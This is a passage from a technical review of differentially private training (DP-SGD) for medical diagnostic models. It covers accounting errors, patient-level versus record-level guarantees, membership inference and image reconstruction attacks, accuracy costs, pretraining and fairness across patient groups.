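**Batch normalization** layers mix the records in a batch, so one patient's record can affect every gradient in it. Clipping limits only the length of each gradient. In a batch of 16, removing a record takes away its own gradient, of length up to $C$, and can change each of the other 15 by up to $2C$. The sum could therefore change by as much as $31C$, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change of $C$. The layers also store running averages of the training data in the finished model, without any noise.

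Every ResNet in the thesis contains batch normalization layers, which would break the privacy guarantee unless the program froze them during training. But these layers probably don't explain the remaining attack success. On MNIST at ε = 1, the attack AUC was about 0.56 for a small network without batch normalization and about 0.55 for the same network with it.

DP-SGD should clip each record's gradient separately, but some software averages the gradients of a group of records, called a micro-batch, and clips only the average. Adding or removing one record can then reverse the clipped average, changing it by up to $2C$ instead of $C$, which has the same effect as halving the noise.

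The thesis states that its micro-batches were the same size as its batches. Taken literally, this means that the program clipped one average per batch, although the author may have meant that there were as many micro-batches as records, which would be correct. With batches of 16, the thesis gives a noise multiplier of 1.023 for ε = 1 and 0.489 for ε = 10. Clipping one average per batch would effectively halve the first multiplier to about 0.51, so a model with a stated ε of 1 would really have an ε of almost 10.

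The thesis shuffles the training images and goes through all of them in each epoch, but its privacy accounting assumes that every batch is an independent random sample. The ResNet18 at ε = 0.1 trains for 20 epochs with a noise multiplier of 6.269. If an attacker saw every step and knew which batch contained the target record in each epoch, the record would shift the attacker's combined evidence by $\sqrt{20}/6.269$, or 0.71 standard deviations. This corresponds to an ε of about 2.6 and an advantage of up to 0.28.

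Almost all of the improvement from 2.6 to 0.1 therefore depends on independent sampling, so with shuffled batches the true ε could be well above 0.1. This probably doesn't explain the high advantage in the COVID-19 experiment, because an attacker who sees only the finished model's predictions would find the weaker guarantee hard to exploit.

A developer usually tries several learning rates, batch sizes and model designs on the private data and keeps the best. One patient's record can change which settings perform best, so the choice reveals a little about the data. The thesis tested batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths on an unprotected prototype, then used the general settings for private training. That choice was made without protective noise, and the stated ε doesn't account for what it reveals.

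The leak is probably small in practice, since a choice among eight settings reveals at most three bits about the whole dataset. Running the trials with DP-SGD gives a proper privacy guarantee, but it can raise the total ε substantially. If each of 20 trials has ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the developer accounts for them as if their results were all published, the total ε is about 5.5. Choosing the settings on public data avoids this increase. The researchers already had a public collection of pneumonia X-rays, which they used for pretraining.

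**Wrong or missing accounting.** Some researchers add noise without calculating what it guarantees. A 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on synthetic X-rays from a generator that was supposed to be differentially private. The classifier reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the best model without privacy. The study reported its noise settings but not ε.

Lange and colleagues put those settings into a standard DP-SGD calculation. For one participating hospital after 500 rounds of training, they got an ε above 5 × 10¹³. They inferred the number of rounds from the study's graphs, but no plausible correction to that number would make the guarantee meaningful. An ε this large means the noise was tiny compared with the gradients it was supposed to hide. Even the study's most private setting gave an ε of 19.6.

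An audit with a weak attack might not have caught this. Anyone who knows the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps can repeat the privacy accounting in minutes, without training a model. But the calculation can't detect batch normalization or a mistake in the clipping code, so a developer also needs to check the program.

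## Does the guarantee cover a patient or only a record?

Standard DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide one training example, so its guarantee covers a patient only if that patient contributed a single record. A woman with five mammograms in the training data can shift the sum of clipped gradients up to five times as far as one example can. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) warns that one person's examples often resemble each other, so a guarantee for each example may not stop a model from leaking information about the person.

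The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ by one privacy unit. Under a record-level guarantee the unit is one record, and under a patient-level guarantee it is everything one patient contributed. Both guarantees use the same inequality, so a paper can report "ε = 1" for either. The difference in unit may explain why some patients exceeded the record-level limit in the audit by Knolle and colleagues.

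### Five records at ε = 1

A record-level guarantee does imply a weaker one for patients, which researchers call group privacy. To derive it, remove a patient's $k$ records one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus δ, and the later factors also multiply the earlier δs. After $k$ removals, the guarantee is

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\;\; k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta\right)$$

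For a patient with five records in a model trained at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 5 and δ = 5 × e⁴ × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.0027. The limit on an attack's advantage rises from 0.46 to 0.99. The usual rule is that δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of patients, so the new δ is too large for a dataset with more than about 370 patients.

The formula slightly overestimates δ because it replaces each δ term with the largest one. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) uses a tighter version that adds the actual terms, which lowers δ in this example to about 0.0009 but leaves ε at 5.

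Gaussian noise again leaks less than the general formula allows. With a plain Gaussian mechanism, five records shift the result by at most five times as many standard deviations as one record does. The table applies both calculations to a model with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each record:

| Records from one patient | ε for the patient | δ for the patient | Highest attack AUC, plain Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
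| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0027 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 19 | 19 | above 1, so no guarantee | above 0.999 |

The last row is roughly the average for the EMBED mammograms. A day-long ECG cut into 17,000 windows would be far beyond the end of the table.

DP-SGD samples records at random, so a patient's records usually land in different batches. If each of five records has a 1% chance of entering a batch, about 95% of batches contain none of them, 4.8% contain one, and 0.1% contain two or more. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (2024) gives a procedure that uses these probabilities to calculate the exact guarantee for a group of records.

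The general formula can fail to give a finite ε here. For a run with 2,000 steps, a sampling rate of 1%, a noise multiplier of 1 and a target δ of 10⁻⁶, the paper reports that a standard program returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records. To meet the target δ for the group, the program has to start from a much smaller δ for each record. That raises the record-level ε, which requires an even smaller δ.

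A developer can keep $k$ small by capping the number of records per patient and discarding the rest. Which of a patient's records are kept must depend only on that patient's own records. Otherwise, one patient's data could affect which of another patient's records enter the training set. With a cap of one, the record-level and patient-level guarantees are the same, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out, so ordinary DP-SGD is enough.

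With a higher cap, the developer has to add more noise for everyone, including patients with only one record. For the tasks it analysed, *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) found that if the guarantee relied on group privacy, the error from the noise did not shrink when each person contributed more samples.

### How patient-level DP-SGD works

Patient-level DP-SGD samples and clips patients instead of records. Järv, Pahikkala and Airola (2026), in *Patient Privacy in Differentially Private Diagnostic Models*, describe a version that places no cap on the number of records. One step goes as follows:

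1. Select each patient independently with probability $q$.
2. Calculate the gradient for every record of each selected patient, and add up that patient's gradients.
3. If a patient's sum is longer than the clipping norm $C$, scale it down to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped sums of all selected patients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry.
5. Divide by the expected number of records in a step, and update the parameters.

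Adding or removing a patient changes the total by at most $C$, whether that patient has one record or 50. The standard accounting for DP-SGD therefore still applies, but ε and δ now describe the guarantee for a patient rather than a record.

Suppose $C$ is 1 and a patient has ten similar mammograms, each with a gradient of length 0.8 in the same direction. Record-level DP-SGD would leave every gradient unclipped, so the ten images would shift the sum by 8 if they were all in one batch. Patient-level DP-SGD scales that shift down to 1. A patient with a single image and the same gradient would contribute 0.8, so the ten images together count for little more than one. Limiting the shift protects the patient, but the model also learns less from patients with many records.

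*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) presents a similar algorithm for text. According to Järv and colleagues, the main difference is that it samples a fixed number of each selected person's records at every step, while their own algorithm uses all of them.

Patient-level training requires the developer to know which records belong to the same person. Järv and colleagues note that public medical datasets rarely include patient identifiers. A patient who appears under two identifiers, perhaps after visiting two hospitals, would count as two patients, and the guarantee would cover each set of records separately.

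### Which method gives the best diagnoses?

Järv and colleagues compared three ways to protect patients at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁷: keeping one record per patient, keeping up to three or seven and applying group privacy, and training at the patient level on all records. For group privacy, they used a tighter calculation than the general formula. The number of records per patient differs greatly between their two datasets.

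One was PTB-XL, in which most patients have a single ECG. The researchers trained the model to detect six conditions, such as atrial fibrillation, and its diagnostic AUC is the average over the six. The other was ISIC 2020, a collection of 33,126 close-up images of skin lesions from 2,056 patients, or about 16 per patient. The researchers trained the model to detect melanoma and tested it on 600 images from an earlier collection. Each diagnostic AUC is the median over 15 training runs.

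| Task and method | Training records | Noise multiplier | Diagnostic AUC | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, one record per patient | 15,023 | 1.77 | 0.90 | 0.87–0.91 |
| ECG, up to three, group privacy | 17,153 | 4.37 | 0.79 | 0.73–0.85 |
| ECG, patient-level | 17,418 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Melanoma, one record per patient | 2,056 | 2.53 | 0.61 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Melanoma, up to three, group privacy | 6,167 | 4.10 | 0.67 | 0.64–0.68 |
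| Melanoma, up to seven, group privacy | 12,314 | 5.57 | 0.65 | 0.63–0.66 |
| Melanoma, patient-level | 33,126 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.66–0.72 |

The same ECG model reached 0.98 without differential privacy. Järv and colleagues did not train a melanoma model without it, but they cite a best result of 0.87 in the 2017 competition that used the same test images.

The number of records per patient explains most of the pattern. Keeping one ECG per patient discarded only 14% of the training records, so it did little harm. Raising the cap to three recovered most of those records, which gave 14% more data, but the privacy accounting then had to allow for three records from any patient. This more than doubled the noise multiplier, and the diagnostic AUC fell by 0.11.

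In the melanoma data, keeping one image per patient discarded 94% of the images. The full training set had just 584 melanomas, and if the reduced set had the same proportion, it contained about 36. Almost every patient had at least three images, so a cap of three tripled the training data, which improved the model despite the extra noise. A cap of seven doubled the data again but did slightly worse than a cap of three.

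Patient-level training used all the images and had the lowest noise multiplier, partly because a larger dataset allows a lower sampling rate. The researchers aimed for about 1,024 records per step, which is half of the data when each patient has one image but only 3% of the full collection.

However, the benefit is smaller than the noise multipliers suggest. Three percent of 2,056 patients is only about 64 people per step, each contributing at most one clipped sum. With one image per patient, a step has about 1,024 separately clipped gradients, so the useful signal can be much larger relative to the noise. Järv and colleagues acknowledge that clipping affects patient-level training more when patients have many records, but in their experiment the trade-off was still favourable.

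On the melanoma images, the advantage of patient-level training over a cap of three is less certain than the medians suggest. The confidence intervals overlap, and they reflect only the variation between training runs. The choice of the 600 test images, 117 of which show melanoma, adds a standard error of about 0.03 to each result, although every method was tested on the same images. The researchers also used the same clipping norm for a single record's gradient as for a patient's summed gradients, and choosing a norm separately for each method could change the ranking.

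The ECG result for group privacy may be partly due to unstable training. Järv and colleagues had to lower the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.1 to stop training from diverging. Both the one-record and three-record methods worked best at learning rates just below the point where training failed. They suggest that ε = 10 may be close to the strongest protection that still gives a usable model on this dataset.

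Patient-level training took about three times as long for the same amount of data. It took four hours on the full melanoma collection, compared with ten minutes on a subset with one image per patient, mostly because the full collection had 16 times as many images.

The researchers ran no attacks, so they measured the downsides of each form of protection but not how well it works in practice. The guarantee is fairly loose. With plain Gaussian noise, ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁷ allows an attack AUC of up to about 0.89 against a single patient.

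### Records from different people can also be related

Patient-level training hides one patient's contribution, but not what many patients have in common. In a paper first titled *Differentially Private Learning Does Not Bound Membership Inference* (2020), Humphries and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit these similarities to exceed the limit on the advantage.

The limit relies on the coin-toss game that defines advantage, in which members and non-members are drawn independently from the same population. In an equivalent game, the coin toss decides which of two records goes into the training set. The two possible training sets differ by one record, so the definition of differential privacy applies directly.

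In practice, a hospital trains a model on its own patients, and an attacker later tests people from elsewhere. The coin toss then determines only whether the attacker holds a member's record or an outsider's, and the two kinds of record may look different. Humphries and colleagues give the example of a training set of only bright images, with only dark images outside it. An attacker can identify every member by its brightness without querying the model, so no amount of noise added during training could prevent this attack.

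This example is unfair to DP-SGD, as they acknowledge, because the attacker learns nothing from the model. They therefore propose a fairer test, in which members and non-members look the same before anyone sees the model. All the training records come from one subpopulation, such as a hospital, chosen at random from several. A non-member comes from a subpopulation chosen by a separate random draw. The attacker can learn which subpopulation supplied the training data only from the model.

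Suppose there are five hospitals and an attacker can tell from the model which one supplied the training data. An attacker who calls every record from that hospital a member will find all the members and wrongly flag one in five non-members. The advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is therefore 0.8, although the limit for independent records is 0.05 at ε = 0.1.

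Hiding the hospital would require treating its entire dataset as one group. Humphries and colleagues note that the noise would have to grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. For a group of 10,000 related records to have an ε of 1, each record would need an ε of 0.0001. A model trained with that much noise would learn practically nothing.

### Tests with clusters, hospitals and a health region

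Humphries and colleagues tested this with two existing attacks, the loss threshold and the shadow-model attack, neither of which uses knowledge of the groups. They also ran a version of each experiment in which they shuffled the same records before dividing them into members and non-members. The difference between the two results is how much the grouping helped the attack.

The artificial clusters mentioned earlier had the largest effect. A US census dataset had 10,000 members from one cluster and 10,000 non-members from another. A smaller dataset, on criminal defendants in Florida, had 2,059 of each. On the census data, the attack's advantage was close to 1 for models with ε = 1 or higher, although the limit at ε = 1 is 0.46. At ε = 0.01, the models were so noisy that the advantage fell below 0.1. The researchers acknowledge that such a sharp division is very unlikely to occur naturally.

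*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), the paper's later version, adds more realistic ways of dividing members from non-members. The researchers used four public datasets of patients tested for heart disease, from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, with details such as age, cholesterol and fasting blood sugar. The attack had a clearly higher advantage when all the members came from one hospital and the non-members from the other three than when the researchers shuffled the patients.

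Even with shuffled patients, the attack's advantage slightly exceeded the limit. Humphries and colleagues attribute this to a familiar mismatch, in which training uses non-overlapping batches but the privacy accounting assumes independent sampling. The advantage may also have been inflated because the researchers chose the attack's threshold on the same small group of patients they used to measure its success. The threshold choice doesn't explain why the hospital and shuffled results differ, since both used the same attack.

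They also used the Texas hospital records from Shokri and colleagues' study to train a model that predicts a patient's main procedure. The members all came from health region 3, and the non-members came from the rest of the state. The attack again did better than on shuffled records, but the increase was smaller than for the heart patients, probably because the regions' patients are more alike. The model was only slightly more accurate on its members than the model trained on patients from all regions.

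Differences in how researchers prepare data can have the same effect. Two public datasets contain records from the 1994 US census, but different teams selected the records using different rules. When members came from one dataset and non-members from the other, the attacks worked considerably better than on shuffled records, and DP-SGD did little to stop them. Hospitals also differ in how they select patients and code their records, so two hospitals with similar patients could still have distinguishable data.

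A developer might not notice the problem. Humphries and colleagues also trained income-prediction models on mostly men, with the gender column deleted. The models were about as accurate on new people as on people in the training data, provided the new people included the same share of men. A hospital that audits its model using only its own held-out patients would similarly see no sign that outsiders are easy to tell apart from the hospital's own patients.

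### Does the attack detect participation or resemblance?

Humphries and colleagues proved that the limit on the attacker's advantage holds for any training set, however closely related its records are, if the attacker has to tell whether one particular record was swapped for another. None of this means that differential privacy is broken, and they do not describe it as flawed.

The results do change how we should interpret a correct answer. Suppose that a memory clinic has 2,000 patients, all with dementia, in a city of 200,000. It trains a model on 1,000 of them. An attack that perfectly recognizes the clinic's patients, but can't tell which ones trained the model, would give these results:

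| People tested | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the city | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 199,000 | 0.995 |
| Only the clinic's patients | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 |

This attack detects whether someone resembles the clinic's patients. Across the city, it looks like an almost perfect membership inference attack, but it would also flag a patient who had refused to let the clinic use their record. No individual's participation affects the answer, so there is no individual effect for DP-SGD to conceal.

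Humphries and colleagues consider the objection that an attack using a shared property violates the privacy of a group instead of an individual. They reply that membership inference is a statistical game, and that an attacker who uses the property to guess better is still guessing about one person. They note that location privacy researchers likewise count it as an individual violation when an attacker uses correlations between a person's locations.

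Their argument about the harm is convincing. An insurer who flags all 2,000 clinic patients as being in the training data is wrong about 1,000 of them, but still infers the correct diagnosis for those 1,000 because all the clinic's patients have dementia.

But this doesn't show that DP-SGD failed to hide those patients' participation. As with the attack on the two public X-ray models, testing that requires comparing them with patients from the same clinic whose records the developer left out of training. Only the result of that comparison can be checked against ε.

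The distinction also matters for choosing a defence. Humphries and colleagues recommend training on data that represents the whole population, so that members don't stand out as a group. The developer of a pneumonia detector could do this by combining records from many hospitals. A model that predicts the course of dementia has to be trained on patients with dementia, so its developer can't follow this recommendation. The developer could still combine records from several clinics to hide where a patient was treated, or restrict who can query the model.

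### What a model teaches about people outside the data

Like the earlier model that predicts blood pressure, any medical discovery can expose people whose data was not used. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise the premium of any known smoker, including those who took no part in the study. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) uses this example to criticize definitions of privacy that compare what an attacker believes before and after a data release. Such definitions count any general discovery as a privacy violation.

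Differential privacy limits only what can be learned about a person because their record was included. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Ullman, 2021) contains a statement on this point by a group of researchers that included Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, two of the inventors of differential privacy.

The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose an attacker has someone's ECG and thinks there is a 5% chance that the person has a certain heart disease. A hospital then releases a model trained without this person's record, from which the attacker learns that 60% of people with this ECG pattern have the disease. The attacker's estimate rises from 5% to 60%, and differential privacy does not prevent this.

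If the hospital had included the person's record and trained at ε = 0.1, the attacker's estimate would have fallen between about 55% and 65%. This range comes from setting δ to 0 and applying the definition twice, once assuming the person has the disease and once assuming they don't. It holds whatever the attacker knew beforehand.

Attackers can use the same kind of general knowledge to fill in missing parts of a medical record. Humphries and colleagues describe work by Fredrikson and colleagues on a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose depends partly on a patient's genes, so an attacker with the rest of a patient's record could use the model to infer missing genetic information, even if the record was never in the training data.

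## What does DP-SGD cost in diagnostic accuracy, and do cheaper measures work?

DP-SGD lowered diagnostic accuracy in most of the medical studies that measured it. The drop ranged from a point or two of diagnostic AUC to a complete loss of diagnostic ability. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients, which affects every parameter during training. It therefore doesn't fit the description of differential privacy that Georg Kaissis gave the Technical University of Munich, which was of small modifications to the training data "that do not affect the model's calculations".

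### Why small datasets, large models and rare conditions lose most

The noise that DP-SGD adds to the averaged gradient in one step has a length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}/L$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, $C$ the clipping norm, $d$ the number of trained parameters and $L$ the batch size. The useful part of the averaged gradient can hardly be longer than $C$.

Over many steps, the useful parts add up while the noise partly cancels. In the best case, every gradient has length $C$ and points the same way for all $T$ steps. The useful part then adds up to $TC$ and the noise to $\sigma C\sqrt{dT}/L$. The developer can't choose $\sigma$ freely, because the privacy target fixes it. For $N$ training records, the earlier approximation for long runs gives $\sigma \approx L\sqrt{T}/(N\mu)$ when $\sigma$ is well above 1, where $\mu$ is the Gaussian measure of leakage. Most of the symbols then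 cancel:

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\mu N}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With δ = 10⁻⁵, $\mu$ is 0.27 at ε = 1 and 1.67 at ε = 8, which gives:

| Training records | Trained parameters | Ratio at ε = 1 | Ratio at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 5 million | 18 | 112 |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 million | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 (last layer only) | 43 | 264 |

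This calculation does not come from the studies below and is useful only for comparing situations. Real gradients partly cancel one another, so the true ratio is lower. But noise in many directions hardly changes a model's predictions, so a model can still work with a ratio below 1.

Small datasets are common in medicine. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) notes that most medical algorithms approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were trained on fewer than 1,000 samples.

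Learning a rare condition is like training on a small dataset, because the model learns to recognize the condition only from the records that show it. If those are 1% of the records, the signal-to-noise ratio for learning the condition is 100 times lower. Developers normally compensate by giving rare cases more weight in the loss, which makes their gradients longer, but clipping shortens them again.

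The batch size cancels out of the formula only while $\sigma$ is well above 1. Small batches push the required $\sigma$ below 1, where leakage rises steeply. At $\sigma = 0.5$, leakage is about 3.7 times what the simple relationship predicts, so the developer has to add more noise than the table shows. Large batches avoid this problem but require more computation per step. In the final version of *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), Ziller and colleagues got their best results on a large collection of scans with batches of 3,328 images under DP-SGD and 16 without it.

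### How much accuracy do protected models lose?

Mohammadi and colleagues found in their review that protected models usually perform close to unprotected ones at an ε of 5 to 10, but that many lose a lot of accuracy at an ε of about 1. One brain MRI classifier was 90% accurate both without protection and at ε = 10, and 82% accurate at ε = 1. A skin lesion classifier's accuracy fell from 69% without protection to 61% at ε = 10 and about 43% at ε = 3.

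Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues used much more data in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (2024). They pretrained a network with 4.9 million parameters on one hospital's X-rays, then trained it on 153,502 chest X-rays from a German university hospital. The diagnostic AUC, averaged over eight findings, was 0.897 without differential privacy, 0.874 at ε = 7.89 and 0.831 at ε = 0.29.

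The researchers describe the result at ε = 7.89 as 97% of the unprotected AUC. That makes the loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing scores 0.5. The chance that the model ranks a patient with a finding below one without it rose from 10.3% for the unprotected model to 12.6% at ε = 7.89, an increase of almost a quarter, and to 16.9% at ε = 0.29. The privacy guarantee covers only a single X-ray, and these patients had about four each.

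The same team trained a second model, without pretraining, to detect pancreatic cancer from 975 CT scans. Its AUC was 0.997 without DP-SGD, 0.993 at ε = 8 and 0.956 at ε = 1.06. The task was evidently easy, which helps explain why so few scans were enough. The reported ε values may be too low, because the researchers calculated the sampling rate as 512 divided by 1,625, the size of the whole collection. If each step used about 512 of the 975 training scans, the rate was 0.53 instead of 0.31, which would make the true ε higher.

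The worst results come from *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020), which used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and records of 21,877 intensive-care stays.

| Task and model | AUC without protection | AUC with protection | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Death in intensive care, neural network | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2.65 |
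| Stay longer than 3 days, logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.54 |
| Stay longer than 3 days, neural network | 0.67 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Need for blood-pressure drugs, logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Need for blood-pressure drugs, neural network | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 14 findings on chest X-rays, neural network | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The losses were largest where positive cases were rare, as with deaths and many X-ray findings. The researchers conclude that DP-SGD isn't ready for off-the-shelf use in health care. They also conclude that linear models lose less than neural networks, which their figures support for two of the three intensive-care tasks.

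The poor X-ray result is probably due more to the training settings than to the privacy protection itself. The AUC had already fallen to 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, which guarantees practically no privacy.

### What pretraining recovers

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) later did much better on the same NIH X-rays by starting from a model already trained on chest X-rays. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, they reported an AUC of 0.737 with ε at most 1, though for five findings instead of 14.

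They trained a network with 49.5 million parameters on each of five X-ray collections from four countries, starting from each of five sets of initial weights. One set was random, one came from pretraining on labeled everyday photographs (ImageNet), and one, DINOv3, came from pretraining on 1.7 billion unlabeled web images. The other two came from training on 153,255 X-rays in MIMIC-CXR to detect the same five findings, one with ordinary training and one with DP-SGD. The table gives the average diagnostic AUC over the five collections.

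| Starting point | No protection | ε at most 9 | ε at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| ImageNet | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| DINOv3 | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary training | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Chest X-rays, DP-SGD | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |

Without protection, the choice among the four pretrained models made little difference, because training on the hospital's own data could make up for weaker pretraining. At ε of at most 1, the choice made a difference of up to 0.15. A model that already recognizes pneumonia needs only small corrections, so the noise does less damage. The advantage was largest on the smallest collection, with 12,000 training images, where X-ray pretraining beat ImageNet pretraining by 0.31.

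The comparison slightly favours the X-ray models, because they used a lower learning rate under DP-SGD than the other three. The protected versions also learned fairly little from the new data. Tightening ε from 9 to 1 lowered the best starting point's score by only 0.009, and in seven of the 100 protected runs, all seven starting from X-ray models, the best version came after the first pass through the data. A hospital in this position should also test the pretrained model without further training, since using it unchanged reveals nothing about the hospital's own patients.

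Training fewer parameters also helped. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained network and trains small added matrices and the last layer. The researchers tried it with X-ray pretraining on two collections, and it roughly halved the loss at ε of at most 1, from 0.038 to 0.018 on one and from 0.055 to 0.025 on the other.

The privacy guarantee covers only the images used in the stage trained with DP-SGD. The best-performing setup pretrains on MIMIC-CXR without that protection, so an attacker could try to infer from the finished model whether a patient's images were in that dataset. Ziller and colleagues consider pretraining on non-public medical data unacceptable for this reason and trained all their models from scratch. Pretraining on everyday photographs avoids this risk to patients but improves accuracy less.

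Pretraining with DP-SGD gave each MIMIC-CXR image a privacy guarantee of ε = 7.93 but lowered AUC after protected training by about 0.05. The pretrained model still outperformed DINOv3 in 18 of 20 comparisons.

### Very large ε stops reconstruction but not membership inference

Ziller and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with DP-SGD, but only at values of ε too large to guarantee any protection in theory. They used three datasets. RadImageNet has 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which the researchers divided into those that need immediate treatment and those that don't. The third has 131 CT scans on which the model outlines the liver and any tumours. The scores, in percent, measure correlation with the correct answers for the first two datasets and overlap with the correct outline for the third.

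| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 (RadImageNet: 32) | ε = 10⁹ (RadImageNet: 10¹²) | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| HAM10000 | 15.6 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Liver | 42.8 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Liver tumours | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

The model trained on the largest dataset lost little accuracy even at ε = 1, while the model trained on 131 scans could hardly find tumours at ε = 20.

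The researchers then tested whether a very large ε still stops an attacker from reconstructing images. They simulated a dishonest server in federated learning that controls the model's design and puts a special layer in front of the network. For one image $x$, the gradient of that layer's weights $W_i$ is the image multiplied by the gradient of its bias $b_i$, so the server recovers the image with a single division:

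$$x = \frac{\nabla_{W_i}\mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial b_i}$$

Without noise, the attack recovered nearly every image. With noise at ε = 10⁹ (10¹² for RadImageNet), it recovered none well enough to count as a success.

The same noise would not hide membership from that server. Suppose an image's gradient has length $C$ and spreads evenly over 50,000 numbers, roughly one per pixel of a 224 × 224 image. Each number is then about $0.0045C$. For HAM10000 at ε = 10⁹, the noise multiplier is 0.02, so the noise on each number is more than four times its size, and a reconstructed pixel is mostly noise. But an attacker who already has the image can compare all 50,000 numbers with the expected gradient at once. The image's presence shifts the combined result by 1/0.02, or 50 standard deviations, which leaves no doubt about membership. Inferring membership from only the finished model's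 predictions would be harder, but DP-SGD at this ε would give no useful guarantee against it.

Ziller and colleagues don't offer these settings as protection against membership inference, and they say smaller values of ε remain relevant where a hospital needs that protection. They think the attack has very little practical relevance, because someone who already has a patient's record has little reason to attack a model. This objection fails when the record doesn't show the diagnosis, as with the routine blood panel in a cancer cohort. Kaissis co-wrote both this paper and the later audit by Knolle and colleagues, which treats membership inference as a serious threat.

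The recommendation to use at least a little noise is still sensible, since it barely reduces accuracy and stops a damaging attack. But it is based on today's attacks, and a better one could succeed because the theoretical limit on reconstruction at ε = 10⁹ is 100%.

### Who bears the loss

Older patients lost more than younger ones in the German X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues:

| ε | Diagnostic AUC, under 30 | Diagnostic AUC, 80 and over | Difference |
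|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.916 | 0.882 | 0.035 |
| 7.89 | 0.897 | 0.855 | 0.042 |
| 1.06 | 0.877 | 0.830 | 0.047 |
| 0.29 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.052 |

The size of the group can't explain this, because patients under 30 supplied less than 3% of the training images. The researchers suggest that young people's X-rays are easier to read, partly because young patients cooperate better during imaging. The pattern was similar for diagnostic findings. At ε = 7.89, the loss in accuracy for a finding barely correlated with its number of examples (0.06), but it tended to be larger for findings that were already hard to detect without privacy protection.

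The team concludes that private training largely doesn't amplify discrimination. One of its measures supports this, since the accuracy gap between patients aged 80 and over and everyone else shrank from 2.7 points without protection to 1.6 points at ε = 0.29. But the gap in AUC grew by half.

Good pretraining also reduces the drop in diagnostic performance for the worst-served patients. In the 2026 pretraining study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, the worst age or sex group, usually patients aged 70 and over, lost an average of 0.059 with X-ray pretraining and 0.177 with ImageNet pretraining at ε of at most 1. A small difference between groups can also result from poor performance overall. The randomly initialized models had the smallest difference between age groups because they were close to guessing for everyone.

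That may also be why Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the usual gaps between Black and white patients and between men and women did not widen. They also used influence functions, which estimate how much each training record helps or harms the prediction for a new patient. In the model of deaths in intensive care, the average helpful influence of patients who had died fell from 2.28 without privacy protection to 0.04 at ε = 3.54, so the model could learn almost nothing from their records about who is likely to die.

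The researchers also report, on weaker evidence, that white patients replaced Black patients as the most helpful group for predictions about Black patients. At ε = 3.54, the average influence on Black patients was 0.12 for Black training patients and −0.40 for white ones, which would suggest that Black training patients were still more helpful. However, influence varied between patients by far more than the difference between these averages.

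Few others have checked. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined fairness under differential privacy.

People with rare diseases and people from under-represented groups are the most exposed to attack when a model is trained without DP-SGD, according to Nature Asia's summary of the audit by Knolle and colleagues. They may also be the patients a model learns least from when it is trained with DP-SGD, because it then learns least from cases that resemble no others. Feldman's theory of memorization predicts both the greater exposure and the weaker learning.

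DP-SGD protects the patient whose record is in the training data, but it can worsen the diagnosis of a future patient with the same rare condition. No study here has measured both exposure and lost accuracy for the same groups, so the size of this conflict is unknown. The German results suggest that rarity alone doesn't determine which patients lose accuracy.

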